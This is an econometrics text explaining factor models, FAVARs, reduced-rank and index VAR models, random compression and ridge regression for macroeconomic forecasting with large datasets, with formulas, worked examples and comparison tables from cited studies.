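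### When the factors are weak

A factor is weak if it moves only a few series, or moves many of them only slightly. Take again 100 series, 200 months, independent idiosyncratic components with variance one, and a single factor with variance one. Every series now has a loading of $\lambda$ instead of 1. Let $\theta = N\lambda^2$. A standard result in random matrix theory, for Gaussian data with large $N$ and $T$, gives the squared correlation between the first principal component and the true factor:

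$$R^2 = \frac{1-(N/T)/\theta^2}{1+1/\theta} \quad\text{if } \theta>\sqrt{N/T},$$

and zero otherwise. The denominator reflects the noise that would remain even with the best weights. The numerator shows the loss from having to estimate those weights.

| Loading | Share of each series' variance due to the factor | $R^2$ with the best weights | $R^2$ with principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
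| 0.30 | 8% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 0.15 | 2% | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 0.10 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.08 | 0.6% | 0.39 | 0 |

With a strong factor, estimating a hundred weights loses almost no forecast accuracy, unlike estimating the hundred regression coefficients in the earlier example. The whole panel helps to determine the weights, and their errors mostly cancel when the forecaster averages the series. With a loading of 0.08, the simple average would still have a squared correlation of 0.39 with the factor, but the first principal component is essentially noise. Using that component as a predictor adds sampling error to the forecast without adding information.

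Irrelevant series make a weak factor harder to find. Adding 300 series that do not respond to the factor leaves the $R^2$ at 0.99 when the loading is 1, but lowers it from 0.62 to 0.42 when the loading is 0.15, and from 0.25 to zero when the loading is 0.10. Irrelevant series did little damage in Stock and Watson's simulations because the factors there were strong.

When idiosyncratic components are correlated, the leading principal component can miss the common factor, because it captures the largest source of co-movement, which may be a group of closely related series. Martin, Luati and colleagues (2025), in *Factor-Driven Network Informed Restricted Vector Autoregression*, simulated one common factor alongside five groups of series, each with its own co-movement. When the factor's eigenvalue was smaller than the largest eigenvalue of the idiosyncratic part, removing the leading principal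 component did not remove the common factor.

The evidence from actual data is mixed. Dijk and Cho (2026), in *Tail-robust estimation of factor-adjusted vector autoregressive models for high-dimensional time series*, drew random subsets of 5 to 108 series from FRED-MD and found that the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix grew roughly in proportion to the number of series. A pervasive factor would produce this pattern, but so would a few large groups of related series, because larger subsets contain more members of each group. The largest eigenvalue also does not show whether the smaller factors are pervasive. Several smaller factors in Stock and Watson's data, such as those for stock returns and housing starts, look more like categories of series in the panel than forces that move the whole economy.

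### Using leads and lags to find the factors

Principal components use only the correlations between series in the same month. Forni, Hallin and colleagues (2003), in *The Generalized Dynamic Factor Model*, argue that this wastes information when some series lead others. Suppose one series is $u_t$ plus noise and another is $u_{t-1}$ plus noise, where $u_t$ is an unpredictable common shock and all variances are one. In their same-month average, the common part and the noise each have variance 1/2. If the forecaster delays the leading series by a month before averaging, both series contain the same shock, and the common part's variance rises to 1 while the noise's stays at 1/2.

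The generalised dynamic factor model therefore keeps the lags explicit:

$$x_{it} = b_{i1}(L)f_{1t} + \dots + b_{iq}(L)f_{qt} + \xi_{it}.$$

Each $b_{ij}(L)$ is a list of weights on the current and past values of a dynamic factor, and $\xi_{it}$ is the idiosyncratic component. An earlier method by the same economists estimated the common part by shifting and averaging the series in this way. But recovering the latest shock from a lagging series requires that series' future values, which are not available at the end of the sample, where forecasts start.

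Their 2003 method avoids the problem in two steps. They first use the correlations at all leads and lags to estimate the common and idiosyncratic parts of the panel's variances and covariances. They then form weighted averages of the current month's series, choosing the weights to maximise the ratio of common to idiosyncratic variance, and use these averages to forecast the common component. If the idiosyncratic components are uncorrelated, the averages are the same as ordinary principal components computed after dividing each series by the standard deviation of its idiosyncratic component. A noisy series then gets less weight than it would after the usual standardisation. A separate, simple model can forecast each idiosyncratic component.

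Forni and colleagues compared the two methods on four kinds of simulated panel. The results below are for 100 series and 200 periods, close to the size of a macroeconomic dataset. They give the squared error in the common component as a share of its variance, first for a forecast one period ahead and then for an estimate of its past values.

| Simulated panel | Forecast, two-step | Forecast, principal components | Past values, two-step | Past values, principal components |
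|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor, no delays | 0.773 | 0.770 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| Two factors, up to three lags | 0.328 | 0.349 | 0.061 | 0.091 |
| One factor, delays differ by group, unequal noise | 0.249 | 0.256 | 0.055 | 0.134 |
| One factor, delays differ by group, equal noise | 0.253 | 0.250 | 0.066 | 0.117 |

The two-step method reconstructs the past much better than principal components, but it reduces the forecast error by at most 6 percent, and in two of the four panels principal components forecast very slightly better. Its forecasting advantage is larger in short samples: with 50 series and 20 periods, its error in the third panel is 0.668, compared with 0.775 for principal components. For a forecaster with several hundred months of data, these simulations give only a modest reason to prefer the more complicated method. Stock and Watson tried a simpler way of using lags. They added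 last month's value of every series to the panel before computing the components, but this did not improve their forecasts of real activity.

### The factor-augmented VAR

A diffusion index forecast does not say how the factors themselves evolve. The factor-augmented VAR (FAVAR) does, because it includes them in a small VAR as though they were ordinary variables. Bernanke, Boivin and Eliasz (2004), in *Measuring the Effects of Monetary Policy*, introduced it to study how interest rate decisions affect the economy. With three estimated factors and a short-term interest rate $r_t$, the system is

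$$z_t = c + A_1 z_{t-1} + \dots + A_p z_{t-p} + u_t, \qquad z_t = (\hat F_{1t}, \hat F_{2t}, \hat F_{3t}, r_t)'.$$

With four lags, each equation has 17 coefficients, only four more than in the three-variable VAR. Each of the other series in the panel depends on the factors and the interest rate through its loadings, and on its own idiosyncratic component.

Bernanke and colleagues wanted to fix three problems with small VARs. Central banks and investors watch far more data than a small VAR contains, so part of what looks like a policy surprise in the VAR may be a response to information it lacks. Choosing one series to represent a broad concept such as real activity is somewhat arbitrary. And a VAR can show the effects of a policy change only on the variables it includes. These are problems of measuring cause and effect, but the first two also matter for forecasting.

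A FAVAR forecasts a year ahead by iterating the whole system forward month by month. Stock and Watson considered this approach but chose direct regressions, because a joint model of the factors and the target has more parameters, and errors in estimating them could harm the forecast. With three or four factors and a few lags, this problem seems minor, so the choice between a FAVAR and a diffusion index is mostly a choice between iterated and direct forecasts.

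### What the factors leave behind

In Stock and Watson's data, the first six factors explained 39 percent of the variance of the 215 series. Much of the rest is noise, but some of it is predictable. In a diffusion index regression, the target's own lags can capture the persistence of its idiosyncratic component, but not links between series, such as the one between building permits and housing starts.

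A factor-adjusted VAR adds these links. It first estimates the common part $\hat\Lambda\hat F_t$ and subtracts it from the data, then fits a VAR to the remainder:

$$e_t = A e_{t-1} + v_t.$$

The forecast of a series is the sum of the forecasts of its common and idiosyncratic parts. With 122 series and one lag, the matrix $A$ has 14,884 coefficients, which is again too many parameters. The usual remedy is the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero. The lasso makes sense only after the factors are removed, because common movement would otherwise link almost every series to every other.

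Martin and colleagues restrict the matrix differently. They sort the series into groups according to how their remainders move together, set every coefficient between groups to zero, and estimate those within groups by OLS. They tested this on 122 FRED-MD series from the August 2022 vintage, covering 1960 to 2019, with eight factors and a rolling window of 480 months. They forecast industrial production growth one month ahead for each month from 2000 to 2019. The reported MSE was 0.0074 with the grouped VAR, and 0.0077 both with the factors alone and with the factors plus a lasso VAR.

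The improvement is about 4 percent if these figures are mean squared errors. But they may well be root mean squared errors, which would make the reduction in MSE about 8 percent. An MSE of 0.0074 in log growth would imply typical errors of more than 8 percent in a single month, and industrial production did not move by nearly that much in any month of the period. The test covers one target at one horizon and includes neither an autoregression nor a small VAR.

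Martin and colleagues' simulations help explain the lasso's result. When they generated data with real links within groups, the lasso version had an MSE of 1.95, compared with 1.91 for the factors alone and 1.87 for the grouped VAR. The remainder was predictable, but the lasso's estimation errors outweighed the benefit. They also simulated data from a pure factor model and used too few factors to forecast it. The grouped VAR improved the forecast by picking up the missing factors, even though the idiosyncratic part contained nothing predictable. An improvement from modelling the remainder therefore does not prove that the links between series are idiosyncratic.

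A few extreme months can also distort both the principal components and the VAR coefficients. Stock and Watson's outlier rule deletes such observations, but Dijk and Cho replace any value beyond a threshold with the threshold itself, so that a collapse in employment still counts as a large fall. They choose the threshold by cross-validation, picking the one for which the covariances of the capped data in one half of the sample best match those of the uncapped data in the other half. They then estimate the factors by principal components and the VAR for the remainder by lasso.

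The comparison between capped and uncapped versions of the same model used 108 FRED-MD series from 1960 to 2023, with seven factors, a rolling window of 120 months and one-month-ahead forecasts. A statistical test checked for periods when one version forecast significantly better. The capped version did better for 54 series and worse for three, with no significant difference for the other 51. The gains were largest when the estimation window contained a crisis, rather than during the crisis, because capping keeps past extremes from distorting the coefficients but does not help predict new ones. Both versions include a VAR for the remainder, so the comparison supports capping the data but does not test whether that VAR is worth adding.

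## How do reduced-rank and index models restrict a large VAR?

Principal components summarise how the series move together in the same month, so the leading one may be useless for forecasting. Suppose a panel has three standardised series. Two are unpredictable returns on different stock markets, with a correlation of 0.5. The third is unrelated to them and has a correlation of 0.8 between one month and the next. The first principal component is the average of the two returns. Scaled so that its squared weights add up to one, it has a variance of 1.5, against 1 for the third series. A forecaster who keeps only this component discards everything predictable in the data.

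With a reduced-rank or index model, the forecaster starts from the VAR instead and lets past values affect the future only through a few weighted sums, chosen to best predict the whole system. In this example, one sum is enough, and it contains only the third series.

### Keeping the predictable part

Let $Y_t$ be the list of $n$ series in month $t$, with their means removed, and let $x_t$ stack their values in the previous $p$ months, $np$ numbers in all. The VAR is then $Y_t = Bx_t + \varepsilon_t$, where $B$ has $n$ rows and $np$ columns. Reduced-rank regression requires $B$ to have rank $q$, smaller than $n$, which means that

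$$B = AC,$$

with $A$ of size $n\times q$ and $C$ of size $q\times np$. The $q$ weighted sums in $Cx_t$ are the only predictors, and $A$ contains each series' response to them.

To find the best $B$ of this form, start with the OLS estimate $\hat B$ and its fitted values $\hat Y_t = \hat B x_t$. Let $W$ be a matrix that determines how much errors in the different series count. For any other $B$, the weighted sum of squared errors is

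$$\sum_t (Y_t-Bx_t)'W(Y_t-Bx_t) = \sum_t (Y_t-\hat Y_t)'W(Y_t-\hat Y_t) + \sum_t (\hat Y_t-Bx_t)'W(\hat Y_t-Bx_t).$$

The cross products vanish because OLS residuals are uncorrelated in the sample with every lagged value. The first sum on the right does not depend on $B$, so the task is to find the rank-$q$ predictions closest to the OLS fitted values. The singular value decomposition does this. Put the fitted values in a $T\times n$ table $\hat Y$ and write

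$$\hat Y W^{1/2} = d_1u_1v_1' + d_2u_2v_2' + \dots + d_nu_nv_n'.$$

Each $u_i$ is a pattern over time, each $v_i$ is a set of weights across the series, and the numbers $d_i$ run from largest to smallest. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the closest table of rank $q$ keeps the first $q$ terms. If $V_q$ contains $v_1$ to $v_q$, the estimate is

$$\hat B_q = W^{-1/2}V_qV_q'W^{1/2}\hat B.$$

Principal components come from the same decomposition, but of the data rather than the fitted values.

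A common choice for $W$ is the inverse of the sample covariance matrix of $Y_t$, which makes each $d_i^2/T$ a squared canonical correlation. The first canonical correlation is the highest correlation that any weighted sum of this month's series can have with any weighted sum of the past values. The next is the highest among sums uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. In the stock returns example, the canonical correlations are 0.8, 0 and 0. Samadi and Herath (2023), in *Reduced-rank Envelope Vector Autoregressive Models*, give the maximum likelihood estimate for normally distributed errors, which is obtained by computing all the canonical correlations, setting the smaller ones to zero and converting back to coefficients.

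The rank restriction has no effect when there is only one target series, because the fitted values then form a single column, which already has rank one, and the estimate is plain OLS. The method reduces estimation error only because many series share the same few combinations of predictors and all help determine the weights in them. The weights therefore suit the system as a whole, and not necessarily the series the forecaster cares about. A link that matters for only one series, such as the one from building permits to housing starts, enters the model only if it improves the overall fit more than some other combination would.

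Reduced-rank regression also starts from an OLS estimate of the whole VAR, so it inherits the overfitting. If 20 series are unrelated to 80 Gaussian predictors, a standard result in random matrix theory implies that the largest sample canonical correlation will still be about 0.7 with 300 months of data and about 0.46 with 800. The leading combinations can therefore reflect noise when $np$ is not small relative to $T$. Once $np$ exceeds $T$, OLS can fit every series perfectly, and the sample correlations no longer distinguish good combinations from bad ones.

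### Reinsel's index model

The statistician Gregory Reinsel proposed a different restriction in 1983, the multivariate autoregressive index model (MAI):

$$Y_t = \sum_{j=1}^{p}\alpha_j\,\omega'Y_{t-j} + \varepsilon_t.$$

The indexes are $f_t=\omega'Y_t$, where the $n\times q$ matrix $\omega$ contains one set of weights for each index and is the same at every lag. The $n\times q$ matrix $\alpha_j$ contains each series' response to the indexes $j$ months earlier. Cubadda (2025), in *VAR models with an index structure*, describes this as a limited number of channels through which past information reaches the variables.

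Multiplying both sides by $\omega'$ gives

$$f_t = G_1f_{t-1}+\dots+G_pf_{t-p}+\eta_t,$$

where each $G_j=\omega'\alpha_j$ is a $q\times q$ matrix and $\eta_t=\omega'\varepsilon_t$ is the error. The indexes therefore follow a VAR of their own, with $q$ variables and the same number of lags. To forecast 20 series a year ahead with two indexes, the forecaster iterates a two-variable VAR and then uses the $\alpha_j$ to translate the result into forecasts of all 20.

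This is a special property of the model, because weighted sums of the variables in an ordinary VAR usually follow a more complicated process that depends on past errors as well as past values. For example, the sum of two independent AR(1) series with different persistence is not an autoregression of any finite order. Carriero, Kapetanios and Marcellino (2012), in *Structural Analysis with Classical and Bayesian Large Reduced Rank VARs*, raise this as an objection to the FAVAR, since principal components generally have no exact VAR representation either. The objection is probably minor for forecasting, because a VAR with enough lags can approximate such a process well.

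An index is a weighted sum of observed series, whereas a factor is unobserved and takes many series to recover. The index weights can therefore be estimated consistently with five series or with twenty, and the errors $\varepsilon_t$ can be correlated across series in any pattern.

### A case with three variables

Take one lag and one index, with $\alpha=(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.2)'$ and $\omega=(0.5,\,0.3,\,0.2)'$. The coefficient matrix of the VAR is

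$$\alpha\omega' = \begin{pmatrix}0.30&0.18&0.12\\0.15&0.09&0.06\\0.10&0.06&0.04\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every row is a multiple of $\omega'$. The index has persistence $\omega'\alpha = 0.30+0.09+0.04 = 0.43$.

Suppose that this month $Y_t=(1,\,0,\,-1)'$. The index is $0.5-0.2=0.3$, and the forecast for next month is $0.3\alpha=(0.18,\,0.09,\,0.06)'$. For the month after, the expected index is $0.43\times0.3=0.129$, so the forecast is about $(0.077,\,0.039,\,0.026)'$. If the data had been $(1,\,-1,\,-1)'$, the index and all the forecasts would have been zero, just as if every series had been at its average.

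### Unpredictable combinations and useless ones

In the example, the first series minus twice the second is unpredictable, because the two responses, 0.6 and twice 0.3, cancel out. Econometricians call this common serial correlation: each series is predictable, but some combination of them is not. A reduced-rank VAR always has this property. Splitting $C$ by lag gives

$$Y_t = A\,(C_1Y_{t-1}+\dots+C_pY_{t-p})+\varepsilon_t,$$

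and for any weights $\delta$ with $\delta'A=0$, the combination $\delta'Y_t$ equals $\delta'\varepsilon_t$, which is pure surprise. With 20 series and rank two, there are 18 independent combinations of this kind.

The index model instead restricts the right-hand side of the equation. A pattern of past values $v$ with $\omega'v=0$, such as $(1,\,-1,\,-1)'$ above, does not change the forecast of any variable. Hecq, Ricardo and Wilms (2024) explain in *Reduced-Rank Matrix Autoregressive Models* that common serial correlation concerns the left null space of the coefficient matrix, while the index model concerns its right null space.

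With a single lag the two restrictions are the same, because a matrix $\alpha\omega'$ has both properties. With more lags they differ. If the example has a second lag with $\alpha_2=(0.1,\,0.2,\,0)'$, the pattern $(1,\,-1,\,-1)'$ still has no predictive value at either lag. But the first series minus twice the second now responds to the index of two months ago with a coefficient of $0.1-0.4=-0.3$, so it is predictable.

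The difference matters when some series lag behind others. In a reduced-rank VAR of rank one, the forecast of employment is a fixed multiple of the forecast of new orders at every horizon. In an index model with one index, orders can respond to the index after one month and employment after three, but the index must use the same weights on the two series at every lag. A forecaster who thinks business-cycle series share a common driver but differ in timing therefore has some reason to prefer the index model.

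Cubadda and Hecq (2022), in *Dimension Reduction for High Dimensional Vector Autoregressive Models*, impose both restrictions together, with the same combinations on each side:

$$Y_t=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\omega\,\phi_j\,\omega'Y_{t-j}+\varepsilon_t,$$

where each $\phi_j$ is only $q\times q$ and the columns of $\omega$ are orthogonal with length one. The combinations that the past cannot predict then have no power to predict the future either, and a small VAR for $\omega'Y_t$ generates all the dynamics of the large system. The three-variable example does not satisfy this stricter condition. The first series minus twice the second is unpredictable there, but a past of $(1,\,-2,\,0)'$ still moves the index by $-0.1$.

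Cubadda and Hecq point out that a FAVAR is a special case of their model if all the observed series together follow a VAR. Each chosen key variable forms its own combination, and the remaining combinations exclude the key variables. Choosing different key variables would give a different restriction, which they regard as arbitrary. Their application identifies the shock behind most of the common variation over the business cycle, so it provides little evidence about forecast accuracy.

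### Giving each series its own past back

In the index model, a series' own past affects its forecast only through the indexes. In the earlier example with $Y_t=(1,\,0,\,-1)'$, the forecast for the third series is 0.06, although its latest value was $-1$. This is a poor forecast if the series tends to stay near its latest value.

Ignoring a series' own past can make forecasts much worse. *Bayesian Compressed Vector Autoregressions* (Koop, Korobilis and Pettenuzzo, 2016) reports forecasts of the US unemployment rate from a dataset of 129 series. One month ahead, a factor model without unemployment's own lags had an MSE 9.3 times that of an AR(1), while a FAVAR that included them had a relative MSE of 0.74. Unemployment changes little from month to month, so a forecast that does not start from its latest value begins with a large error. The problem had disappeared by twelve months ahead, when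 the factor model's relative MSE was 0.69. An index model can reduce this error by giving unemployment a large weight in one index, but two indexes cannot do this for 20 persistent series.

Cubadda and Guardabascio (2017), in *Representation, Estimation and Forecasting of the Multivariate Index-Augmented Autoregressive Model*, published in a journal in 2019, therefore add an autoregression for each series:

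$$Y_t=\sum_{j=1}^{p}D_jY_{t-j}+\sum_{j=1}^{p}\alpha_j\,\omega'Y_{t-j}+\varepsilon_t.$$

The matrices $D_j$ are diagonal, so each equation again includes the series' own lags, but a series influences the others only through the indexes. If the third series in the example has an own-lag coefficient of 0.5, its forecast changes from 0.06 to $-0.44$. Each equation now has the same form as a diffusion index forecast one month ahead, but with weights that reflect predictive power instead of same-month variance. The indexes no longer follow a VAR of their own, because multiplying by $\omega'$ leaves terms in the individual series, so forecasting further ahead requires iterating the full system.

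The table counts the free coefficients with 20 series, four lags and rank two, leaving out the constants.

| Model | Coefficient matrix at lag $j$ | Count | Free coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted VAR | Any | $n^2p$ | 1,600 |
| Reduced-rank VAR | $AC_j$ | $nq(p+1)-q^2$ | 196 |
| Index model | $\alpha_j\omega'$ | $nq(p+1)-q^2$ | 196 |
| Index-augmented autoregression | $D_j+\alpha_j\omega'$ | $nq(p+1)-q^2+np$ | 276 |
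| Cubadda and Hecq's combined restriction | $\omega\phi_j\omega'$ | $q(n-q)+q^2p$ | 52 |

We subtract $q^2$ because indexes, like factors, are not unique, so four of the 200 numbers in $\omega$ and the $\alpha_j$ are arbitrary.

The unrestricted VAR has 80 coefficients in each of the 20 equations, while either rank restriction averages about 10 per equation and the index-augmented version about 14. With 300 months of data, the earlier formula $K/(T-K-1)$ implies that sampling error adds roughly 37, 3 and 5 percent to the error variance, respectively. These figures are only a rough guide because the equations share $\omega$, but they suggest that restoring the own lags adds little sampling error and should usually improve forecasts of persistent series.

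### Estimating the weights

The reduced-rank VAR has an exact solution, but the index model with several lags does not. The index model's weights multiply its responses, so it is not linear in its parameters. It is linear in the weights when the responses are fixed, and in the responses when the weights are fixed. Reinsel's method for maximising the likelihood uses this property.

The forecaster starts with a guess for $\omega$, computes the indexes, and regresses every series on lags of the indexes by OLS, which gives the $\alpha_j$ and the error covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Holding these fixed, the forecaster multiplies the system by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which makes the errors uncorrelated with equal variances, and estimates a new $\omega$ by OLS. The forecaster alternates between the two regressions, neither of which can lower the likelihood, until the estimates converge. In the index-augmented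 version, the second regression also estimates the own-lag coefficients.

Alternating procedures can stop at a local maximum, so the starting point matters. Cubadda suggests estimating the VAR without restrictions, stacking the coefficient matrices of the different lags on top of each other, and using the leading singular vectors as the first $\omega$. This gives consistent starting values but not the best fit, because it ignores that some coefficients are estimated much less precisely than others. If the starting values are consistent and the forecaster iterates often enough, the result is as good as full maximum likelihood in large samples.

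Carriero, Kapetanios and Marcellino later proved, as Cubadda reports, that Reinsel's estimator is consistent if the number of series, $n$, grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of months. As a rough guide, $\sqrt T$ is about 17 for 300 months and about 28 for 800. These values aren't cut-offs, because the condition describes only what happens as $n$ and $T$ grow without limit. Principal components have no such restriction, and their accuracy improves as series are added.

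Simulations give a similar range. Carriero, Kapetanios and Marcellino found that Bayesian estimates, which shrink the coefficients, were better than maximum likelihood with 15 or 20 series. Cubadda and Guardabascio's simulations with 20 series favoured a version that adds a ridge penalty, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero, in both regressions. So even after a rank restriction has removed seven-eighths of the coefficients, the rest can be noisy enough to need shrinkage. Carriero, Kapetanios and Marcellino had already combined rank restrictions with shrinkage in a 2011 forecasting study.

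Cubadda and Hecq's combined restriction allows much larger systems, because the forecaster can avoid the initial regression altogether. If $\Sigma_y(j)$ is the covariance matrix between this month's series and those $j$ months earlier, the unpredictable combinations have zero covariance with the past at every lag. The columns of $\omega$ therefore span the same space as the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues of

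$$M=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\Sigma_y(j)\Sigma_y(j)'.$$

This method resembles principal components but uses covariances over time instead of covariances within the month. It doesn't require inverting a large matrix, and when the common components affect most of the series, the estimate converges as fast with a growing panel as with a fixed one. But it assumes that all the predictable movement in the panel lies in a few combinations of the series, so a series with its own persistence would need a separate combination.

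### Choosing the rank

Forecasters usually choose $q$ with an information criterion. They estimate the model for each candidate $q$, take minus twice the log-likelihood and add a penalty for each free coefficient, which is 2 for the AIC and $\ln T$ for the BIC. With 20 series and four lags, moving from one index to two adds 97 coefficients. In a sample of 300 months, twice the log-likelihood must rise by more than 194 for the second index to lower the AIC, and by more than 553 for it to lower the BIC.

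The two criteria can easily disagree. Carriero and colleagues fitted an index model with 13 lags to 20 monthly US series from 1959 to 2003. The BIC selected one index and the AIC two. They used three to separate output, prices and financial conditions, although the third index added 275 coefficients and neither criterion supported it. Separating these is a sensible aim in a study of monetary policy, but it is of little use to a forecaster.

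Alternatively, one can test whether the rank is one, then two, and so on, until a test no longer rejects. Carriero and colleagues note that the theory behind these tests assumes a fixed number of series. Cubadda cites several studies in which information criteria selected the rank of a VAR more reliably than likelihood ratio tests. Cubadda and Hecq provide information criteria for their combined restriction and describe a rule by Lam and Yao based on the sharpest proportional drop between successive eigenvalues of $M$.

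For series with trends, the forecaster must choose the number of long-run relationships as well as the numbers of lags and indexes. Cubadda and Mazzali proposed an index model in which the series can share long-run relationships, which also affect the series through the indexes. In their simulations with 6 to 18 series, choosing all three numbers together worked reasonably well with the Hannan–Quinn criterion, whose penalty lies between those of the AIC and BIC.

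### Do the restrictions improve forecasts?

The direct evidence for index models is favourable but limited. Cubadda and Guardabascio tested the index-augmented autoregression on macroeconomic systems of 4 to 40 series, and according to Cubadda's survey it did better than well-known forecasting methods. The survey gives no error ratios, so it does not show whether the gains are large enough to matter. A later version with time-varying coefficients was among the best of many models in a test with 25 quarterly US series and three targets.

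Cubadda, Guardabascio and Hecq also used an index model to forecast financial volatility. They took ten daily estimates of one market's volatility and predicted them from daily, weekly and monthly averages of common indexes. Their model often did better than existing methods. However, ten measures of the same thing are close to an ideal case for a common index, unlike a panel that mixes housing permits with exchange rates.

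Samadi and Herath reduce the number of coefficients further by combining the reduced-rank VAR with an envelope, which separates variation that the past can predict from variation irrelevant to that prediction. Suppose two series are $a+m$ and $a-m$. The past predicts $a$ with an error of variance 1, while $m$ is unpredictable, unrelated to $a$ and has variance 9. Regressing either series on a past value with variance 1 gives a coefficient with a sampling variance of about $10/T$. The average of the two series is $a$, and regressing it on the same past value lowers the sampling variance to about $1/T$. An envelope model estimates which combinations of the series to drop in this way. The dropped combinations must be unpredictable, as in common serial correlation, and their errors must also be uncorrelated with those of the remaining combinations. In Samadi and Herath's simulations and economic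 data, the combined model was more accurate than the other kinds of VAR they compared it with.

Hecq and colleagues work with data that form a table each month, such as four indicators for each of five countries. An ordinary VAR ignores the table structure and needs 400 coefficients per lag for the 20 series. A matrix autoregression keeps the table intact and restricts the indicators and the countries separately, both among the predictors and among the series to be predicted. With rank two in all four places, it has 36 free coefficients per lag, against 144 for an ordinary reduced-rank VAR whose coefficient matrix has the same rank of four. Unlike Cubadda and Hecq's restriction, it also allows the combinations of series that can be predicted to differ from those that are useful as predictors. Hecq and colleagues apply it to US states and to countries in the euro area and North America to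 identify co-movements. Having fewer coefficients should improve forecasts only if, for example, output and inflation are related in much the same way from one country to the next.

### Weights chosen at random

Estimating the weights is the hard part of an index model, and Koop and colleagues avoid it by drawing them at random. In their largest system, with 129 variables and 13 lags, each equation has almost 1,700 lagged values. For each equation, they draw random weights that compress these values into at most about 37 sums. They then regress the equation's series on these sums and its own first lag, which they leave uncompressed because it nearly always helps.

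The weights take three values. Typically, a quarter are positive, a quarter are negative with the same size, and half are zero. There is reason to expect that this can work, because Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved that random compression nearly preserves the distances between points even when the number of dimensions is cut to a multiple of the logarithm of the number of points. Two months with similar data will therefore still look similar after compression.

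A single draw can easily miss what matters for a particular series, so Koop and colleagues repeat the procedure many times and average the forecasts. They weight each draw $r$ in proportion to

$$\exp\left(-\tfrac12(\text{BIC}_r-\text{BIC}_{\min})\right),$$

where $\text{BIC}_{\min}$ is the lowest value among the draws. A draw whose BIC is 10 above the lowest gets less than one percent of the best draw's weight. The target thus influences the result by selecting among random combinations, whereas in an index model it helps to determine the combinations themselves.

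The tests of random compression used FRED-MD data from 1960 to 2014 and systems of 19, 46 and 129 variables. The pseudo out-of-sample forecasts begin in July 1987, use an expanding window and cover seven targets: industrial production, employment, unemployment, consumer prices, producer prices, the federal funds rate and the ten-year interest rate. Random compression was compared with a factor model, a FAVAR and a Bayesian VAR (BVAR) with the Minnesota prior, which shrinks the coefficients towards simple univariate behaviour. On a combined measure that weights the squared errors for each target by the inverse of its variance, one of two versions of random compression had the lowest error in 16 of 18 combinations of system size and horizon.

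Most of this advantage comes from one target. The table gives results for the 129-variable system relative to an AR(1) benchmark. The first three columns of ratios use the combined measure, and the last three are simple averages of the published relative MSEs for the six targets other than the federal funds rate.

| Months ahead | Compression, all seven | FAVAR, all seven | BVAR, all seven | Compression, six | FAVAR, six | BVAR, six |
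|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 12 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

For the funds rate one month ahead, the relative MSE was 1.98 for the BVAR, 1.70 for the FAVAR and 0.89 for compression. The estimation sample includes the years around 1980, when this rate swung sharply, and coefficients fitted to those years were probably a poor fit for the calmer period after 1987. Averaging over many random regressions seems to have protected the compressed VAR from this problem. For the other six targets, the three methods were about equally accurate on average, but their accuracy differed on individual series. For employment three months ahead, the BVAR was clearly the best, with a relative MSE of 0.41, compared with 0.59 for compression and 0.62 for the FAVAR.

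Koop and colleagues also let the coefficients and error variances change over time. With 19 variables, this lowered the combined relative MSE of year-ahead forecasts from 0.95 to 0.92. With 129 variables, it made no difference at that horizon and slightly raised the error of month-ahead forecasts.

The gains over the benchmark are harder to attribute to the large dataset. The AR(1) benchmark uses one past month and the compressed VAR uses thirteen, so some of the improvement for a persistent series like employment growth may come from using more of its own history. The test also doesn't include a VAR with only the seven target variables. The smallest system has 19 variables, and its combined error one month ahead was 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the system with 129.

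## Is shrinkage enough, or does restricting the rank add something?

A rank restriction keeps only a few combinations of the predictors, while shrinkage keeps every predictor but pulls its coefficient towards a preset value, usually zero. Ridge regression, the simplest kind of shrinkage, is nevertheless closely related to a factor forecast.

### Ridge regression and principal components

Ridge regression chooses the coefficients $\beta$ to minimise

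$$\sum_t (y_{t+h}-x_t'\beta)^2+\nu\sum_i\beta_i^2,$$

where $\nu$ sets the penalty on large coefficients. The solution is $\hat\beta=(X'X+\nu I)^{-1}X'y$, which exists even when there are more predictors than months. It is also the Bayesian estimate for a forecaster who believes beforehand that the coefficients are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma_\beta^2$. In that case $\nu=\sigma_u^2/\sigma_\beta^2$, with $\sigma_u^2$ the variance of the regression error, so expecting smaller coefficients means shrinking more.

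The link with factor models appears when the predictors are rewritten as their principal components. Let $z_{it}$ be the value of component $i$ in month $t$ and $d_i$ its variance, which is an eigenvalue of $X'X/T$. The components are uncorrelated in the sample, so $X'X$ becomes a diagonal matrix with entries $Td_i$. The penalty keeps its form, because rotating a list of coefficients does not change the sum of their squares. Each coefficient then has its own separate solution:

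$$\frac{\sum_t z_{it}\,y_{t+h}}{Td_i+\nu}=\frac{d_i}{d_i+\lambda}\times\frac{\sum_t z_{it}\,y_{t+h}}{Td_i},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\nu}{T}.$$

The last fraction is the OLS coefficient. Ridge regression therefore multiplies each component's contribution by $d_i/(d_i+\lambda)$, while a factor regression multiplies it by one or zero. With $\lambda=5$, the multipliers are as follows.

| Eigenvalue | OLS | Ridge | One factor | Two factors |
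|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.91 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

If a panel has a few large eigenvalues and many small ones, the two methods should give similar forecasts. In the hundred-series example, one eigenvalue is 101 and the rest are 1. Random matrix theory gives approximate expected errors for ridge regression with 200 months of data, which can be compared with the earlier results.

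| Forecast | Signal common to all series | Signal specific to one series |
|---|---|---|
| OLS on all 100 series | 2.03 | 2.01 |
| Average of the series | 1.015 | 2.00 |
| Ridge, $\lambda=10$ | 1.03 | 1.85 |
| Ridge, $\lambda=0.5$ | 1.22 | 1.42 |

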